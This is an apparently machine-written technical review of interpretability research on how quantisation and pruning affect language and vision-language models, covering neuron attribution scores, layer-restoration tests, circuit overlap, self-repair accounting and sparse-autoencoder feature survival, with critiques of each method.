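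This conclusion comes from scoring neurons with a method from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. If $h$ is the residual stream just before a neuron adds its output $v$, and $y$ is the right answer, the neuron's score is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(y \mid h + v) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

The method computes both probabilities by applying the unembedding without running the later layers. Like other direct measures, it favours neurons near the output. The top neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B were all in layers 17 to 31, where 31 is the last layer. They also identified earlier "query neurons" that activate these late neurons. If rounding damaged a query neuron, the late neurons it activates would score lower even if their own weights were accurate.

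Wang and colleagues took the lowest score among the original model's 300 highest-scoring MLP neurons as a cut-off, then counted how many neurons in each layer of the quantised model reached it. Any neuron can be counted, so this method avoids the bias of following only the original's top neurons. But the largest drops in the count tend to occur in the layers that had the most neurons among the original 300. If a late layer goes from 60 neurons to 48 and a middle layer from 10 to 8, both have lost a fifth, but the late layer's drop is six times as large.

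The study also compared total scores by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores fell most in the final two layers. In Llama3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones, which does not fit the paper's general conclusion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two model families store facts differently.

The rise in Llama3-8B could also come from using log-probability. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the logit difference in favour of the right one is −2 before the middle layers. Suppose also that quantisation halves what the middle layers add and doesn't affect what the final layers add.

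| Layers | Added to the logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 → 2 | 2.00 → 1.43 |
| Final | 2 → 2 | 0.11 → 0.57 |

The final layers' score rises fivefold although they write exactly the same amount. In the original model, the log-probability was already high before the final layers, so they could raise it only a little. Damage in the middle layers alone can therefore produce the pattern seen in Llama3-8B.

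Tests that change the precision of individual layers also suggest that the last layers are not the main source of the loss in Llama models. In Llama-3-8B, restoring the first and last layers together recovered only 2.2 per cent of the loss, though that test covered 22 varied tasks and used a cruder form of rounding. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested factual recall directly, compressing one layer at a time with 4-bit GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were most sensitive in the early layers, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally sensitive throughout.

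Zhou and colleagues also compressed layers cumulatively, starting from the first, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell sharply after a few layers. This result is less convincing than the single-layer one because they used only prompts that the original model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong. Accuracy therefore had to fall from 100 per cent to zero once every layer was compressed, and the most fragile answers were likely to fail when the first layers were compressed. Repeating the test from the last layer would show how much the order matters.

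Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits corrected 68 per cent of those failures in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of those answers may be so close to changing that any small improvement would correct them, so the result needs a comparison with keeping two other layers at 8 bits. It also needs a count of previously correct answers that the change breaks.

The evidence on Mistral conflicts. Hu and Ramachandran recovered the most by restoring its last layer, while Zhou and colleagues found the early layers most sensitive. The studies used different tasks, rounding methods and directions of testing, any of which could explain the difference.

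To decide the question for the models in *Through a Compressed Lens*, a researcher would use the same factual questions and quantised versions:

1. Divide the layers into blocks of four.
2. Quantise each block alone in the original model, and record the loss of accuracy.
3. Restore each block alone in the quantised model, and record the recovery.

If the last block causes both the largest loss and the largest recovery, it is the main site of damage. If it causes a large loss but little recovery, the model depends on that block's precision, but errors elsewhere are enough to degrade the answers.

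These tests work best when compression is mild. When Zhou and colleagues compressed only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits, accuracy fell to 42 per cent even on prompts that the 4-bit model had answered correctly. If every layer were compressed to 2 bits, restoring any single layer would probably recover almost nothing, and we would learn little about that layer.

### Whether quantisation rewires a circuit

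In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) conclude that pruning mostly keeps a model's circuits, while quantisation forces it to use new ones. They studied BLIP-VQA and LLaVA, which answer questions about images. They compressed the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and the module that passes those vectors to the language model. One version had 4-bit weights, and in the other, the pruning method Wanda had removed the half of the weights with the smallest product of weight magnitude and typical input magnitude.

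They scored components by activation patching, using pairs of images that differed in an object's colour or size. They then compared the 25 most and 25 least important components before and after compression. The table gives the Jaccard overlaps and the average loss of accuracy on three question sets.

| Model | Compression | Top 25 | Bottom 25 | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit | 0.76 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
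| BLIP-VQA | Pruned | 0.72 | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA | 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA | Pruned | 0.76 | 0.44 | 6.7 |

Quantisation kept slightly more of the top 25 components than pruning did, about 22 compared with 21 in BLIP-VQA. The methods differed much more in the bottom 25, where quantisation kept about 7 and pruning about 18.

The bottom ranks may mean very little, because a change of 0.002 can completely reorder several components with scores between 0.001 and 0.003 without affecting the answer. Elluru and colleagues don't give the number of ranked components, which determines how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random lists of 25 would share about 10 components if there were 60 to choose from, and about 3 if there were 200. An overlap of 18 is therefore well above chance, but 7 is not far from it.

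Quantisation may well reorder weak components more than pruning does, but reordering them is different from creating a new circuit. The ranks would matter more if the bottom 25 included components with strongly negative scores. Publishing the scores would show whether it does.

The order within the top 25 is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. In BLIP-VQA, the rank correlation with the original was 0.69 after pruning and 0.51 after quantisation. In LLaVA, it was 0.76 after pruning and 0.47 after quantisation. But correlations based on 25 components are uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and in the results for separate modules, quantisation had a higher correlation than pruning in three of four cases.

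Elluru and colleagues trained crosscoders and classified each feature by its relative decoder norm, scaled so that a feature whose decoder vectors have equal lengths in both models scores 0.5. They set the cut-offs separately for each model and compression method. For BLIP-VQA, "shared" meant 0.45 to 0.66 after pruning but 0.53 to 0.96 after quantisation, so a feature with equal lengths counted as shared after pruning but not after quantisation. To support the claim that pruning preserves more shared features, the cut-offs need to be the same for both methods.

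A fairer study would prune fewer weights, so that both compressed models lose the same amount of accuracy. It would also measure the noise floor by comparing the original model's bottom 25 on two halves of the image pairs.

The paper's safety experiment shows again that patching scores don't predict damage. In a larger LLaVA model, the researchers pruned half the weights in the 30 components with the largest patching effects on refusal. The model then properly refused 32.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 32.6 per cent after they pruned random sets of the same size.

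### Damage that other components repair

Compression can damage a component badly without changing the output much, because other components may respond in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on name prompts like the one about Mary and John. They damaged "retrieval heads", which copy the right name to the output. Their accounting divides the effect into parts that add up exactly:

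$$H = L - R - B - N$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference, and $L$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. $R$ is the effect of copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, and lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. $N$ is the effect of the change in the final normalisation scale.

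The accounting divides every component's output by the undamaged run's scale in both runs. Suppose a retrieval head writes 4 towards the right answer, another head writes 6, and the scale is 2. The logit difference is (4 + 6)/2 = 5. If damage then reduces the retrieval head's output to 1 and the scale to 1.75, the logit difference becomes (1 + 6)/1.75 = 4.

Dividing by each run's own scale would make the other head's contribution seem to rise from 3 to 3.43, although the head still writes 6. Fixing the scale at 2 keeps its contribution at 3 and avoids the false gains that dividing by a changing quantity can create. The retrieval head's contribution then falls by 1.5, the change in normalisation adds 0.5, and the output falls by 1.

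In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues quantised only ten retrieval heads. Those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54 because the other terms compensated for about two-thirds of the loss. Restoring the ten heads would regain only 0.54 logits, since the other terms would no longer be compensating. The restoration test therefore measures how much a component's error affects the whole model's output, not how badly the component itself was damaged.

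That experiment used deliberately poor rounding. With better rounding, the share of the loss that reached the output was 55 per cent in Pythia-410M and 91 per cent in Pythia-12B, though it did not rise steadily between those sizes. In the OPT model family, it was 41 per cent in the smallest model and 98 per cent in the largest. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do more harm in a larger one.

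A separate experiment confirmed that the responses protect the output. When Gupta and colleagues switched off enough retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to remove 0.80 logits, the logit difference rose by 0.07. When they also held selected backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, it fell by 0.73. In Pythia-12B, removing 0.85 logits lowered the logit difference by 0.58 when these heads could respond and by 1.02 when they were held fixed.

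Self-repair can also make components appear to gain importance even though compression did not change them. In these experiments, only the retrieval heads were changed, so the gains in other components must have been responses to that change. In a fully quantised model, the backup heads have rounding errors too, and the accounting does not show whether a gain is a response or an effect of those errors. Restoring only the retrieval heads would help to separate the two.

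### One feature dictionary for both models

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applies the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), a feature dictionary trained only on the original model, to both models' activations on the same text. This avoids training a new crosscoder for each comparison. For each feature, the study computes the correlation between the feature's activations in the two models across all tokens. A feature "survives" if the correlation is above 0.9.

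| Weights | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7-bit | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6-bit | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 4-bit | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. The original Gemma's perplexity was 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with more context, both very high for a model of this kind. The model may not have been working normally, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with a better baseline. Pythia also lost features, and its perplexity worsened at every step.

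Duan also pruned the smallest weights until perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit models. Pruning and quantisation damaged largely the same features, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. The Gemma figure is almost the highest possible for lists of those sizes, so nearly every feature that failed under quantisation also failed under pruning. This result contrasts with the vision-language study, where the amount of damage and the cut-offs differed between methods. It doesn't refute that study, because Duan tested text models and removed only 16 to 18 per cent of the weights.

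To check for false differences, the study compares the original model with itself, which necessarily gives perfect correlations. The 8-bit results are a more useful baseline because they show how much the features change when compression is nearly harmless.

The survival rate also depends heavily on the layer, so a rate from one layer doesn't describe the whole model. With 6 bits, 99.95 per cent of Pythia-70M's features survived at layer 2, compared with 62.4 per cent at layer 4. Errors from earlier layers may have built up by layer 4, or that layer's dictionary may be more sensitive to small changes.

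Correlation also ignores changes in strength. If compression halves a feature's activation on every token, the correlation is still 1 and the feature counts as intact. The slope of the compressed activations against the original ones would be 0.5, and Duan's program already collects the sums needed to calculate it. A frozen dictionary still can't detect a feature that exists only in the compressed model, so finding one would require a dictionary trained on both models.
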